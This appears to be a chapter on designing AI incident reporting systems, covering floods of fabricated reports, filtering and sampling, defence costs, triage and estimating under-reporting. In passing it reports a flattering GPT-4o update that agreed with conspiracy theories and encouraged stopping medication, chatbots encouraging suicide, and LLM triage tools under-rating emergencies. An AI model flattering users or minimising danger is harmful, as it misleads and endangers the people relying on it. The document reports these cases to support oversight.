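In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, asked the public to comment on repealing rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. It received more than 22 million comments, nearly 18 million of which were fake, New York's attorney general reported in 2021. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, many under the names of real people who had not consented. A 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million opposing comments under invented names.

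The names and addresses on the form did little to keep fakes out, because senders could copy both from a purchased list of real people. The regulator could still read and answer the arguments, but the number of comments on each side was almost useless as a measure of public opinion. If an incident database publishes a running total for each company, people could inflate it with fake reports in the same way. Publishing a count only after staff have checked a sample of the reports would give people less reason to flood the database.

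Attackers can also block a channel without submitting any reports. On the day of Russia's parliamentary election in December 2011, automated traffic overwhelmed the website of Golos, an independent election monitor, and people could not open its map of reported violations. Checking the content of reports does not prevent this, but a second way to report, such as a phone line or text number on a separate network, gives people another chance to get through.

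### curl: invented flaws, then real ones

curl is a free program for moving data across networks, and there are perhaps 30 billion copies of it in phones, cars and other devices. A small team maintains it. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid for reports of security flaws, and in its first years roughly one report in six described a real one. The programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000.

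Language models then made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, told the Linux news site LWN that the share of reports describing a real flaw had fallen to one in 20 or 30. He thought the senders wanted the bounty, which ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. The maintainers had to read the code to disprove each invented report, however little effort it had taken to write.

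The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved from the reporting platform HackerOne to GitHub. It returned to HackerOne in March but did not bring back the rewards. By April, 15% to 16% of reports were again turning out to be real vulnerabilities, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). In October, he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that made-up reports had been "practically gone" since the spring.

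Ending the bounty probably helped, but the AI tools were improving at the same time, and many could now find real flaws. The project had also changed platforms twice. Nobody can separate these causes using curl's figures alone.

The volume of reports soon rose again, and by April it was about double the 2025 rate. The share that described real flaws was at least three times as high, so the project had roughly six times as many vulnerabilities to fix. In the May 18, 2026 issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg mentioned 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as the project had once received in two months. In the October 24 issue, he mentioned about ten a day over a weekend and the days that followed.

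The team could dismiss an invented flaw, but each real one needed a fix, a test and a public notice. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) describes the main maintainers as strained and overloaded, and announces that reports will be split by severity to ease the load. Since 26 October 2026, people have had to post less serious vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess and fix them, while serious ones stay private. Under this rule, more than 90% of the submissions in recent years would have been public.

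Ten days later, curl received a single automated email with the subject line "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". It came from a free scanning service, run by Anthropic, that curl had asked to join (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The team confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, considered 36 ordinary bugs, and judged three not to be bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the weakness it warned about.

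Only 11% of the claims were correct as stated, but 91% pointed to something worth fixing. A reporting system that counted the other 89% as false would treat a useful contributor as a nuisance. Similarly, a patient who wrongly reports a "data breach" may have found a real error in their record.

### When everyone complains at once

The excessively flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 led to a surge of genuine complaints. Users said online that the new version agreed with conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not spotted the problem in advance. Dai and colleagues say the company noticed because enough people were posting about the same fault.

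Those posts came suddenly, concerned one company and resembled each other, all of which a filter might associate with an attack. Some people were plainly playing, and posted the model's replies to absurd prompts or to speeches by unpleasant fictional characters. Although these weren't natural uses of a chatbot, the replies showed the same fault as the serious complaints. A filter that deleted sudden bursts of similar reports would have removed the most useful reports of the month.

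To help tell an honest surge of reports from a fabricated one, staff can ask whether the company changed the product just beforehand, whether the reports differ in small details, and whether the reporters used the product before the surge began. They can also try to reproduce the fault. When hundreds of reports describe the same fault, one successful test supports them all. Some people will invent experiences once a real problem is in the news, so finding a few fakes in a surge does not discredit the rest.

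### What gets past a filter

Suppose a channel receives 1,000 honest reports and 20,000 fabricated ones. A filter lets through 95% of the honest reports and 2% of the fabricated ones. The fabricators then study which reports get through and rewrite theirs until 20% of them get through.

| | Honest reports in the queue | Fabricated reports in the queue | Total | Honest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
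| Before the fabricators adapt | 950 | 400 | 1,350 | 70% |
| After they adapt | 950 | 4,000 | 4,950 | 19% |

The filter still blocks four fabricated reports out of five and sorts 81% of all reports correctly. But if staff have time to read 500 reports from the queue, they will now find about 96 honest ones instead of 352.

A stricter filter can raise the share of honest reports in the queue while also rejecting more of them. Suppose the filter again lets through only 2% of fabricated reports, but now keeps only 60% of honest ones. The queue then contains 600 honest reports and 400 fabricated ones, so 60% of it is honest, up from 19%. But the filter has rejected 400 honest reports instead of 50, and staff who look only at the queue will never see them.

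Checking a random sample shows how bad the flood is even after the filter has stopped working well. If staff investigate 200 reports drawn at random from the queue of 4,950 and find that 38 are real, the estimated total is:

38 / 200 × 4,950 ≈ 940

The margin of error is about 270 either way, and the true number in this example is 950. Repeating the check every week would also show when the fabricators had adapted, because even a sample of 50 would contain about 35 real reports before they adapted and only about 10 afterward.

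Staff should sample the rejected reports too, although these are harder to learn from. The original filter's rejected pile now holds 16,050 reports, 50 of them honest. A sample of 200 has a better than even chance of missing all 50. Even if staff found no honest reports in the sample, the pile could still hold up to about 240, so they would need a larger sample before deciding that the filter was harmless.

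Sampling also depends on staff telling real reports from fabricated ones. If they mistakenly accept 5% of the fabricated reports they check, the estimate rises from 940 to about 1,140. Many reports will remain unresolved, particularly if a company won't release its logs. Suppose staff find that 30 of the 200 are real and 110 are fabricated, and can't decide about the other 60. The share of real reports could then be anywhere from 15% to 45%, and staff should publish that range. They still won't know which of the unread reports came from people who need help.

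### What each defence costs honest reporters

Rate limits are the simplest defence. In October 2026 the curl team reduced the number of code changes each contributor could have open at once to two, whether or not they used AI. Such limits slow down a careless person with one account, but someone with 1,000 accounts could still send 3,000 reports a day if each account were allowed three. A limit per internet address would treat a whole hospital as one person. The honest reporters most likely to exceed a limit are those who see many cases, such as a billing clerk with dozens of refusals on file. Reports over the limit should therefore go into a slower queue for staff to review later.

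Limiting the whole channel is even riskier. curl accepted no vulnerability reports during July 2026 to give its maintainers a rest. That was reasonable for an overworked team of software developers, but if a channel for reporting serious harm closes whenever it is flooded, anyone can shut it down by flooding it.

Requiring proof of identity makes it harder to create accounts, but people can borrow names and buy temporary phone numbers. Checking official documents would stop more fake accounts, but it would also drive away people such as a nurse who is afraid of her employer. An outside body could check her documents and tell the reporting system only that she is a real person who has not registered before. She would have to trust that body, and some people in her position won't.

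Proof of use is a lighter requirement. The developer could let a user download a receipt showing that a conversation took place. To keep the receipt from identifying the user, the developer could use a blind signature, a method the cryptographer David Chaum described in the 1980s. The developer would sign the receipt's number without seeing it. It could later confirm that the signature is genuine, but it couldn't tell which customer had that number.

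Requiring a receipt from the company for each reported conversation would stop people from inventing conversations with a product they had never opened. But anyone can open a free account and coax a chatbot into saying something shocking, and each such conversation would earn a valid receipt. The company under suspicion would also issue the receipts, so it could make them hard to get. The stroke patient whose insurer used hidden software never had an account, and so could not have supplied a receipt. A receipt can count in a report's favour, but requiring one would shut out the people who already have the most trouble reporting.

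Looking for *links between accounts* adds no work for the reporter. Staff can compare internet addresses, sign-up times and wording, using the methods for finding near-duplicates. But honest reports can also look linked, since many patients of one clinic might report from its waiting room, and members of a support group may share a template because writing a complaint is hard. Similar wording has also become weaker evidence of a common sender. Stenberg notes in *High-Quality Chaos* that curl now gets very detailed duplicates, more alike than human writers would produce, because reporters use AI to write them. Two strangers who ask similar models about the same fault may well submit nearly the same report. Collecting internet addresses is also risky, because a court could order their disclosure. Staff who need the addresses to detect floods should delete them after a few weeks.

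If each report required a $5 deposit, refundable once the report proved genuine, submitting 20,000 fabricated reports would require $100,000. That might deter a prankster, but probably not an industry ready to spend millions on fake comments. Stenberg decided against charging for curl reports because international payments and disputed charges would create more work, and some people with real findings would stay away. Paying by card would also reveal the names of people who want to report AI incidents anonymously. And if the AI company refused to release its logs, an honest reporter might be unable to prove the report genuine and would lose the deposit.

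The curl team also tried to deter people from sending worthless AI-written reports by threatening to ban and publicly ridicule them. curl's current policy is milder, but the project still publishes every report, valid or not, once the team has dealt with it. That openness is good for a software project, but someone describing a suicidal conversation with a chatbot should never have to risk ridicule or see their words published because a volunteer judged the report invalid.

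Separate queues limit how far a flood can spread. Reports with a hospital's code might go into one queue, reports with a receipt into another, and anonymous reports without either into a third. If 4,000 fabricated reports arrive in the third queue, staff can still work through the first two. This fails if an attacker can choose the queue, for example by ticking "urgent" on every report, so staff should assign reports by what they can check. It also fails anonymous reporters if staff work on the third queue only when the others are empty, because that never happens during a flood. Spending a fixed share of staff time on reports drawn at random from the third queue would at least ensure that some are checked. If staff check 100 anonymous reports a week and 19% are honest, they will find about 19 real ones, and each may describe a fault that other people have unknowingly reported too.

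## Deciding which reports to handle first

Even after staff have moved a flood of fabricated reports into a separate queue, they may have more real reports than they can handle in a day. *Triage* means deciding which to handle first, knowing that other people will have to wait. The order depends on how bad the harm is and on what the people receiving the reports can do about it.

### What "actionable" meant in Haiti

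About a week into Mission 4636, the US military, the main responder, asked for more emergency messages because it could now act on specific reports from the ground. It also told the organisers which kinds it had a mandate to respond to, including requests for water and aid, time-critical medical emergencies, requests for logistical support from hospitals and clinics, and reports of unaccompanied children. That list became the project's definition of "actionable".

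The list reflected the military's mandate as well as the senders' needs. Volunteers put messages about missing relatives into a database of missing people, where they were more likely to help than in a supply convoy's queue, even though the senders could be as desperate as people without water. The responders' capacity mattered too. When volunteers had too many messages to translate, they translated only those that looked important, until the US Coast Guard asked for all of them because it preferred to judge their relevance itself. Responders usually tried to phone the senders anyway. The United States Institute of Peace study describes verifying and triaging the volume of reports as the most significant challenge for the separate Haiti crisis map, whose team coped by sorting them by hand.

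Emergency responders interviewed for a 2018 study by Zade and colleagues called information actionable if they or their organisation could use it at that moment to help solve the problem. By this definition, whether a report is actionable depends on who receives it and when. A report of a family on a roof is actionable for a helicopter crew, but only until their fuel runs out, and it is not actionable for a team with only a truck.

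The same report can therefore be urgent for one organisation and less urgent for another. The stroke patient's insurer can restore her payments today, so her complaint is urgent there. The developer cannot restore them, but it can find out whether the software is misjudging other stroke patients, which may take weeks. Each organisation receiving reports should say what it can do, how quickly, and during what hours before anyone writes a list of urgent categories.

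### Ranking tweets, 2018 to 2021

Researchers have tried to automate this sorting for years. The largest public test was the Incident Streams track of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Incident Streams 2021 off the Deep End* (Buntain, McCreadie and Soboroff, 2022) describes the track's final year, by which time paid assessors had labelled 136,263 tweets from 98 crises.

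Competing systems had two tasks. They first sorted each tweet into one or more of 25 information types, such as weather reports, expressions of sympathy or requests for search and rescue. They then gave it a priority score from 0 to 1, which the organisers converted into four levels:

- low, up to 0.25
- medium, above 0.25 and up to 0.5
- high, above 0.5 and up to 0.75
- critical, above 0.75

The organisers called six of the 25 types "actionable": requests for goods or services, requests for search and rescue, calls to evacuate, emerging threats, new events within the crisis, and newly available services. They chose the types whose tweets assessors had given the highest priority on average. "Actionable" here therefore meant that assessors tended to find such tweets important, whereas in Haiti the responder had supplied the list.

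Wang and Lillis (2021), in *UCD-CS at TREC 2021 Incident Streams Track*, give the median and best results from all the competing systems in 2021. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Task | Median F1 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Information type, six actionable types | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Information type, all 25 types | 0.26 | 0.29 |
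| Priority level, actionable types | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Priority level, all types | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The median system's plain accuracy on information types was 89%, largely because most of the 25 labels do not apply to any given tweet and each one correctly left off counts towards accuracy. From the first year, systems were fairly good at recognising news and sentiment but poor at recognising requests for search and rescue, which were also among the rarest messages.

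A tweet's type was not enough to determine its priority. One of Wang and Lillis's simpler systems gave every tweet the average priority of its type and scored 0.20 on the actionable types. A system that learned to predict type and priority together scored 0.27, though it also used a stronger language model.

Some of the difficulty lay in the assessors' labels. Assessors labelled about 1% of tweets "critical" in earlier years, but 13% in the first round of 2021. Buntain and colleagues suspect a change in how they collected the tweets or in what assessors thought "critical" meant. Only one person labelled each tweet, so nobody could measure how often assessors agreed. Assessors also gave pictures of damage, the most common kind of image, the lowest average priority. Staff who handle AI reports should likewise expect that the most shocking screenshot in the queue may describe a problem that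 is not urgent.

### Language models and the urgent messages they miss

Language models can now do this work without training on labelled tweets. *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets* (Molek, Venable and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models small enough to run on a laptop in a disaster area with no internet connection. The best classifier reached an F1 of 0.89 for reports of injured or dead people but only 0.39 for urgent requests. One model found 82% of the urgent requests, but only 9% of the tweets it flagged were urgent requests, so a person would have to read about 11 flagged tweets to find each one.

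The researchers then asked how much a responder could do with each tweet. They adapted ETHANE, a checklist that British emergency services use, into six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the tweet included a location, what was needed or how to reach the place. Of 1,651 urgent requests, 410 had no yes answers, only 18 had four, and none had more than four.

If staff saw only tweets with at least four answers, the model with the best recall would show them 97 of the 1,651, including 16 of the 18 that qualified. For reports of injured or dead people, it found 355 of 382 but would show staff almost half of all the tweets. Another model would show them fewer than half as many, but it missed 91 of the 382. These figures measure agreement with a larger model, GPT-4o, which supplied the reference answers. One of the researchers checked those answers on 60 tweets. Molek and colleagues also acknowledge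 that they have not shown that responders could act on a high-scoring tweet.

A more basic problem with ranking reports by completeness is that urgent reports can score badly. "Please help, my mother can't breathe" lacks detail, yet someone who can call the sender back should do so at once. An AI report that names no product is incomplete in the same way. Staff should ask for missing details, and lower a report's priority only if nobody can ask.

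Medical triage offers more evidence about the most dangerous error, *under-triage*, or treating an urgent case as less urgent than it is. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covers 960 responses from OpenAI's consumer health tool to clinician-written cases. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as strokes but under-triaged 52% of emergencies overall. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to seek care within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, usually towards less urgent care, when the description included relatives or friends playing down the symptoms.

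Newer models did better on a narrower set of questions about breathing problems. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage in 8% of high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1. Each figure is based on only 50 responses. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* used 39,375 real cases from a Greek hospital to test seven older models. The best of them chose the same urgency level as the physicians 61.7% of the time.

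Human triage is uneven too. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, a study of telephone triage in England, found that the odds of potential under-triage were 66% higher in calls of under five minutes than in calls of 10 to 15 minutes. The odds also varied greatly between clinicians. Short calls may differ in other ways, but the result is a reason to be careful about setting hourly report targets for staff.

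The most useful study for a reporting system comes from Noora Health, a non-profit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month from Indian families on WhatsApp. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia et al., 2026) describes how their first system gave a language model a list of danger signs and asked it to spot emergencies. The clinicians, however, followed a decision tree that nobody had written down. For example, reduced movement of the baby is an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first.

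The clinicians wrote out 231 such rules. In the version that Noora Health now uses, the model only picks out the symptoms and the patient's circumstances, and ordinary software then applies the rules. The reported rates imply these results on 427 test messages, of which 147 were emergencies:

| System | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of danger signs | 83 | 64 | 44 |
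| Model with the clinicians' rules | 123 | 24 | 87 |
| Model picks out symptoms, software applies the rules | 119 | 28 | 73 |

Most of the difference came from writing the rules down. The last two systems scored too closely on this test to tell which was better, but the last one lets clinicians trace a mistake to a specific rule. In one case, it missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167 because the relevant rule applied only to women already enrolled as high-risk. A clinician can widen that rule without retraining anything, and clinicians have added 48 rules since June 2026.

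In live use, nurses have marked 17.8% of the system's emergency flags as false alarms and have not reported more missed emergencies than before. These figures are weaker evidence than the test because a busy nurse may not mark every false alarm, and a missed emergency is recorded only if somebody notices it.

*ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) also found that written rules helped. Language models asked directly to triage notes from phone calls overrated the urgency of up to half the cases, but they did so in at most 2% of cases when the software made them work through the guidelines that nurses use. An AI reporting system could build its own rules in the same way, by asking experienced staff to explain their decisions. A report that a chatbot gave wrong advice about medication might be routine, but if the person has also stopped taking the medication, the report should go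 to somebody immediately.

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of US emergency call centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, and that staff want it to start with routine work such as transcription and translation. Seattle's fire department has used AI on live medical calls since 2023. According to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), the department had not addressed a 2019 memo warning of possible bias related to accents, disabilities and race, and experts want it to suspend the tool until a public evaluation is complete.

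As with trust scores, software should only reorder the queue, never close a report. Staff can also run two models and read the reports that the models rate differently, along with a sample of those that both rate as minor. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) examines disagreement between models as a signal for triaging patients' messages.

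### A priority rule

Suppose staff have two reports in front of them and must choose one. A reasonable rule is to start with the one that prevents the most expected harm for each minute of work:

priority = probability true × severity × share of the harm that prompt action can prevent / handling time

The probability can come from the claim's trust score. Severity needs a common scale, on which 100 might mean a life-threatening injury and 5 a small financial loss. In this example, prompt action could prevent all the harm in both cases.

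| | Probability true | Severity | Preventable share | Minutes | Priority per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 10% | 100 | 1 | 30 | 0.33 |
| Report B | 90% | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.90 |

Report A has the larger expected harm, 10 points compared with 4.5 for report B, but B comes first because it takes much less time to handle. In an hour, staff could handle 12 reports like B and prevent 54 points of harm, or two like A and prevent 20.

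A deadline can reverse this order. Suppose action on A is useless unless staff finish within 32 minutes, while B can wait until this afternoon. If staff start with B, they finish A too late, after 35 minutes, and prevent only 4.5 points. They can prevent 14.5 by doing A first and then B. The preventable share should therefore measure what would be lost by waiting. For B, that loss is close to zero over the next half hour, so B's priority falls below A's.

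Harm that is still spreading has a similar effect. If the fault in A would harm four more people just as badly before tomorrow, A's severity rises from 100 to 500 and its priority from 0.33 to 1.67, well above B's.

The inputs are guesses, so small differences between scores mean little. If the probability of A were 30% instead of 10%, A would score 1.0 and overtake B even without a deadline. A two-minute phone call may be a better first step than either full investigation. The severity scale also needs an upper limit. Without one, a report with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true and a severity of a million would score far above A, so anyone could reach the top of the queue by claiming a catastrophe.

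### When reports arrive almost as fast as staff can handle them

A team that can handle ten reports a day might seem safe with nine arriving. But reports arrive irregularly, and staff cannot save the time they lose on a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and handling times and one report handled at a time, the average wait before staff start on a report is:

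wait = (arrivals / capacity) / (capacity − arrivals)

| Arrivals per day, with capacity for 10 | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 days |
| 8 | 0.4 days |
| 9 | 0.9 days |
| 9.5 | 1.9 days |
| 9.9 | 9.9 days |

Going from 9 to 9.9 new reports a day adds 10% to the work but makes the wait 11 times as long. At 12 a day, the backlog grows by about 60 reports a month, and the wait grows with it, until somebody adds staff or stops reading some of the reports.

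The priority rule determines which reports wait longest. Under *static* priorities, staff always take the most urgent class first. Under *accumulating* priorities, each report gains points as it waits, so an old minor report eventually overtakes a new serious one. Accumulating priorities can give every class a reasonable wait while staff have time to spare. But *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* (Oz, Shneer and Ziedins, 2020) shows that when arrivals approach or exceed capacity, this method makes every class wait a very long time, including the most urgent. Static priorities can keep the most urgent class moving even in an overloaded system.

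A priority order works only if staff update it. *Waiting time analysis in a finite-capacity multi-server systems with dynamic priorities* (2026) models patients whose condition worsens while they wait. If staff move these patients into the urgent class, giving that class more priority can shorten waits for both classes. If they don't, shortening one class's wait lengthens the other's. Staff handling AI reports should likewise reassess a report when they receive a second complaint about the same fault or learn that a patient has an operation next week.

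Under a static order in an overloaded system, staff will never reach some minor reports, so the operators need to decide in advance which reports staff will not read. They could stop promising individual attention to minor reports once the backlog of those reports exceeds a week's work. Software would still link them to known flaws and count them, and staff would read a random sample. The operators should explain this in the automatic reply, so that someone with a serious problem can add details or seek help elsewhere.

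### Four classes for AI reports

Staff cannot calculate a score for every report before reading it, so they need a few classes they can assign quickly. The response times here are a proposal, and a real system would have to adjust them to its staff and to what developers and deployers can do. Laws set separate deadlines for companies' own reports.

| Class | Example | First human response | First action |
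|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to a person now | A chatbot is encouraging someone who is planning suicide | 15 minutes, day and night | Help the reporter reach emergency services, then alert the company |
| Fault spreading across users | A new version tells people to stop taking their medication | 4 hours | Try to reproduce the fault and alert the developer |
| Serious past harm | An invented drug claim led to the wrong treatment | 1 working day | Ask the company to preserve its logs, then investigate |
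| Minor fault | A shop's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours | No promise | Link to similar reports and sample |

Keeping the 15-minute promise requires someone on duty at all hours. An incident database run by a few editors cannot make that promise, so its form should show an emergency number before the first question.

The classes depend on the reporter's answers, and people may play down what is happening, as the relatives did in the ChatGPT Health test. Factual questions that are easy to answer, such as "Has he stopped taking his tablets?" or "Is anything due to happen by a certain date?", should work better than asking how serious the problem is. Software that scans for suicidal language is an unreliable substitute. In the same test, ChatGPT Health showed crisis messages more often when patients described no specific method of suicide than when they described one.

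Staff should sort reports by class first, and can then use the priority rule within each class. This keeps quick billing complaints, however many there are, from delaying a call to someone in danger.

### Small harms to many people

One objection to this order is that reports of minor faults will always have to wait. Suppose a benefits office's chatbot gives the wrong deadline for a $20 payment and 300 people complain. Each complaint describes a small loss, so it goes into the last class, perhaps with a severity of 1. Staff will handle any report of a serious injury first, and the chatbot will keep giving the wrong date.

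The mistake here is to score the complaints one at a time. If staff link them and estimate that the chatbot will mislead another 5,000 people unless somebody corrects it this week, the severity of the flaw is 5,000. With a 90% chance that the reports are right and ten hours of work to get the date fixed, the priority is:

0.9 × 5,000 / 600 minutes = 7.5 per minute

That is more than eight times report B's score. The fault also belongs in the second class, because it is still spreading. So the rule can account for small harms, as long as someone has linked the reports and estimated how many people the fault affects. Some small harms are visible only in totals, so staff won't find them by reading reports one at a time.

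Adding up harms can also give too much weight to minor ones that affect many people. If an irritating turn of phrase bothers ten million people and each case counts as a thousandth of a point, the total is 10,000 points, as much as 100 life-threatening injuries. Few people would consider those equally bad. Some of the academics Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted severity ratings to distinguish harm to individuals from harm to society. Recording the worst harm to any one person separately from the number of people affected would at least let staff see which contributes more to a score. How to weigh the two is a value judgement, and the people running the reporting system should publish theirs so that reporters can challenge it.

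## What many reports together can show

Staff who estimate that a benefits office's chatbot will mislead another 5,000 people are using 300 complaints to draw conclusions about people who never complained. Counting the complaints is not enough for this, because the total depends on three things at once:

reports = number of uses × share that cause harm × share of harmful uses that somebody reports

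False reports also add to the count, but the count can mislead even without them. The table compares two invented products, a popular chatbot and a tool that writes up medical appointments.

| | Chatbot | Medical tool |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in a month | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Uses that cause harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harmful uses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that somebody reports | 10% | 2% |
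| Reports | 100 | 20 |
| Reports per million uses | 10 | 20 |

The chatbot receives five times as many reports as the medical tool, although each use of the medical tool is ten times as likely to cause harm. Per use, the medical tool receives twice as many reports. That still understates the tenfold difference in harm because patients, who may not know that software wrote the notes, are a fifth as likely as chatbot users to report a harmful case.

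A developer knows how much people use its product and could publish the figure. The reporting rate is harder to find, because nobody has a list of the people who experienced an incident but didn't report it.

### Text messages and collapsed buildings in Haiti

Crisis mappers argued in public about how much a large number of reports can show. In October 2010, Patrick Meier wrote in *How Crowdsourced Data Can Predict Crisis Impact*, a post on his blog iRevolutions, that text messages from Port-au-Prince could "predict, with surprisingly high accuracy and statistical significance" where the earthquake had damaged buildings. If so, the messages could save responders a lot of time, because most had arrived within ten days, while the full damage assessment took two months, even with more than 600 volunteers helping to grade the damage from aerial photographs.

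Meier was describing research at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Relationship between the spatial distribution of SMS messages reporting needs* (Corbane, Lemoine and Kauffmann, 2012) compared 1,645 reports from the Haiti crisis map with 161,281 buildings in a square of the city about 9 km across. The volunteers had graded 33,796 of those buildings as very heavily damaged or destroyed. The researchers counted the reports within various distances of the damaged buildings, then compared the counts with simulations in which reports and damage were unrelated. They found more reports than chance would produce at distances of about 1 to 3.5 km, but no significant link below 1 km, perhaps because people moved somewhere safer before texting.

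The researchers also built a model from the reports and a sample of 1,000 damaged buildings, and its map of the damage looked much like the map of the actual damage. In a comment on Meier's post, Nicolas Maisonneuve objected that the researchers had needed the expensive damage survey to build the model, so the model had not yet saved anyone the cost of a survey. Another commenter asked whether the researchers had simply found that more buildings are damaged where there are more buildings.

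Kristian Lum, a statistician working with the non-profit Benetech, tested that objection in a post on her blog, kldivergence (2011). Using nearly the same data (1,651 messages and 33,153 damaged buildings), she reproduced the original result. She then replaced the damaged buildings with a random sample of all buildings and found a similar link at similar distances, which suggests that the locations of the messages at least partly reflected where the city was.

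Lum then divided the area into 900 squares, each about 300 metres across. She ran three versions of an analysis to test whether the number of messages in a square helped predict the number of damaged buildings there, after accounting for how many buildings the square contained.

| What Lum allowed for | Change in expected damage per extra message | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Damage in proportion to the number of buildings | −0.24% | 0.013 |
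| Also a higher share of damage in dense squares | −0.18% | 0.066 |
| The number of buildings and its square root | Not given | 0.41 |

The p-value is the probability of a link at least this strong if the messages added no information. Ball, Klingner and Lum (2011) concluded in *Crowdsourced data is not a substitute for real statistics* that anyone looking for the worst damage should go where there are the most buildings, and that the messages might even mislead them slightly. Most of the messages asked for food, water or medical help, and few came from some badly damaged areas, such as the neighbourhood of Saint Antoine.

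The evidence that squares with more messages had less damage is weak. Lum's method assumes that squares with the same number of buildings and messages vary only modestly in damage, but her printed results show about 26 times as much variation as the method allows for. Correcting for this would make the margin of error about five times as wide, and even the effect in the first row would be indistinguishable from zero. Her finding that the messages added little is better supported, at least for squares of the size she used. As she acknowledged, those squares were smaller than the distances at which the original study had found a link.

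Meier replied in iRevolutions' *An Open Letter to the Good People at Benetech* (2011) that detailed building maps are often not available in time, and that nobody had proposed replacing them with text messages. He also mentioned a more elaborate "Tobit" analysis that showed a positive link, but gave no figures. Lum answered that Tobit models are meant for continuous measurements, not counts. Corbane and colleagues' paper, published the following year, lists two items for future work: a comparison with a Tobit model and a study of how building density affects the predictions.

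One result in that paper does favour Meier. The reports were much more strongly associated with badly damaged buildings than with undamaged ones. But dense districts also lost a larger share of their buildings, so density could explain some or all of this difference.

The exchange settles only that, in Port-au-Prince, a link between messages and damage did not show that the messages contained information a building map lacked. Neither side tested how useful the messages would be in a city without a map, or for finding people who need water. Both sides agreed that the messages were valuable as individual requests for help.

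Benetech's *Issues with Crowdsourced Data Part 2* (2011) compares the mistake to judging children's reading by their shoe size. Children with bigger feet do tend to read better, but only because they are older. Staff running an AI incident reporting system can make the same mistake. If one hospital sends 40 reports about a transcription tool and another sends 10, staff should first ask how many appointments each hospital recorded with the tool. If the first recorded four times as many, the difference in reports doesn't show which hospital has the bigger problem.

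Benetech also warned that message counts would be far more misleading as a measure of violence, because perpetrators try to stop people from reporting. The places with the fewest messages might then be among the most violent. Similarly, a company that punishes staff for reporting AI errors may look safer than one that encourages reporting.

### Using repeat reports to estimate the reporting rate

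Cities have a similar problem with complaints about potholes and fallen trees. A neighbourhood that reports fewer of them may have fewer, or its residents may be less inclined to report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) shows how to separate these explanations using only the reports.

Their method relies on several people reporting the same tree. The first report shows that the tree has fallen. The researchers then count how many more reports arrive before an inspector visits or a fixed period ends. They leave out the first report because every tree in the records has one, so including it would make residents look more willing to report than they are. They also remove repeat calls by the same person. The reporting rate is then:

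rate = further reports / days between the first report and the end of counting

This assumes that reports of a given kind of incident arrive at random but at a steady average rate. Under that assumption, the average wait for a first report is 1 divided by the rate, even though nobody recorded when the tree fell. Here is an invented example with two neighbourhoods:

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
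| Fallen trees that somebody reported | 10 | 10 |
| Days of counting, all trees together | 100 | 100 |
| Further reports in that time | 20 | 5 |
| Reports per tree per day | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Average wait for a first report | 5 days | 20 days |

The number of reported trees is the same, but Southside probably had more fallen trees. If a tree lies in the street for 30 days before somebody clears it without a report, the chance that nobody reports it in that time is:

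Northside: e^(−0.2 × 30) ≈ 0.2%

Southside: e^(−0.05 × 30) ≈ 22%

Southside's ten reported trees are therefore about 78% of the total, which would be about 13.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and more than 900,000 in Chicago. People reported hazardous problems faster than minor ones, but even for similar problems, some neighbourhoods reported three times as quickly as others. In New York, reporting was faster in densely populated areas and in those with higher incomes, more graduates and a larger white population. A city that responds to reports in the order they arrive will therefore tend to help those areas first. The researchers checked their estimates using storms, since they knew roughly when the trees had fallen. New York's parks department is using the results to adjust how it responds.

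When nobody reports an incident, there are no repeat reports to count. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) uses reports from neighbouring areas instead. If a storm has flooded the streets on every side of a neighbourhood with no reports, that neighbourhood has probably flooded too. Using reports from just after a storm, the model predicted later reports better than simpler methods did. It relies on the assumption that neighbouring places have similar problems, because without some such assumption nobody can tell an unreported flood from a dry street.

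A comparable AI system might flag that ten clinics have complained about the same transcription software while an eleventh clinic that uses it has sent no reports. Staff should call the eleventh clinic before assuming that the software works better there.

Liu and colleagues' method is harder to apply to AI incidents, because most of them happen in private and no second person will ever report them. Many people may report the same *flaw*, and the method could estimate the rate of these reports. But that rate depends on both how many people the flaw harms and how readily they report it, and it can jump after a news story.

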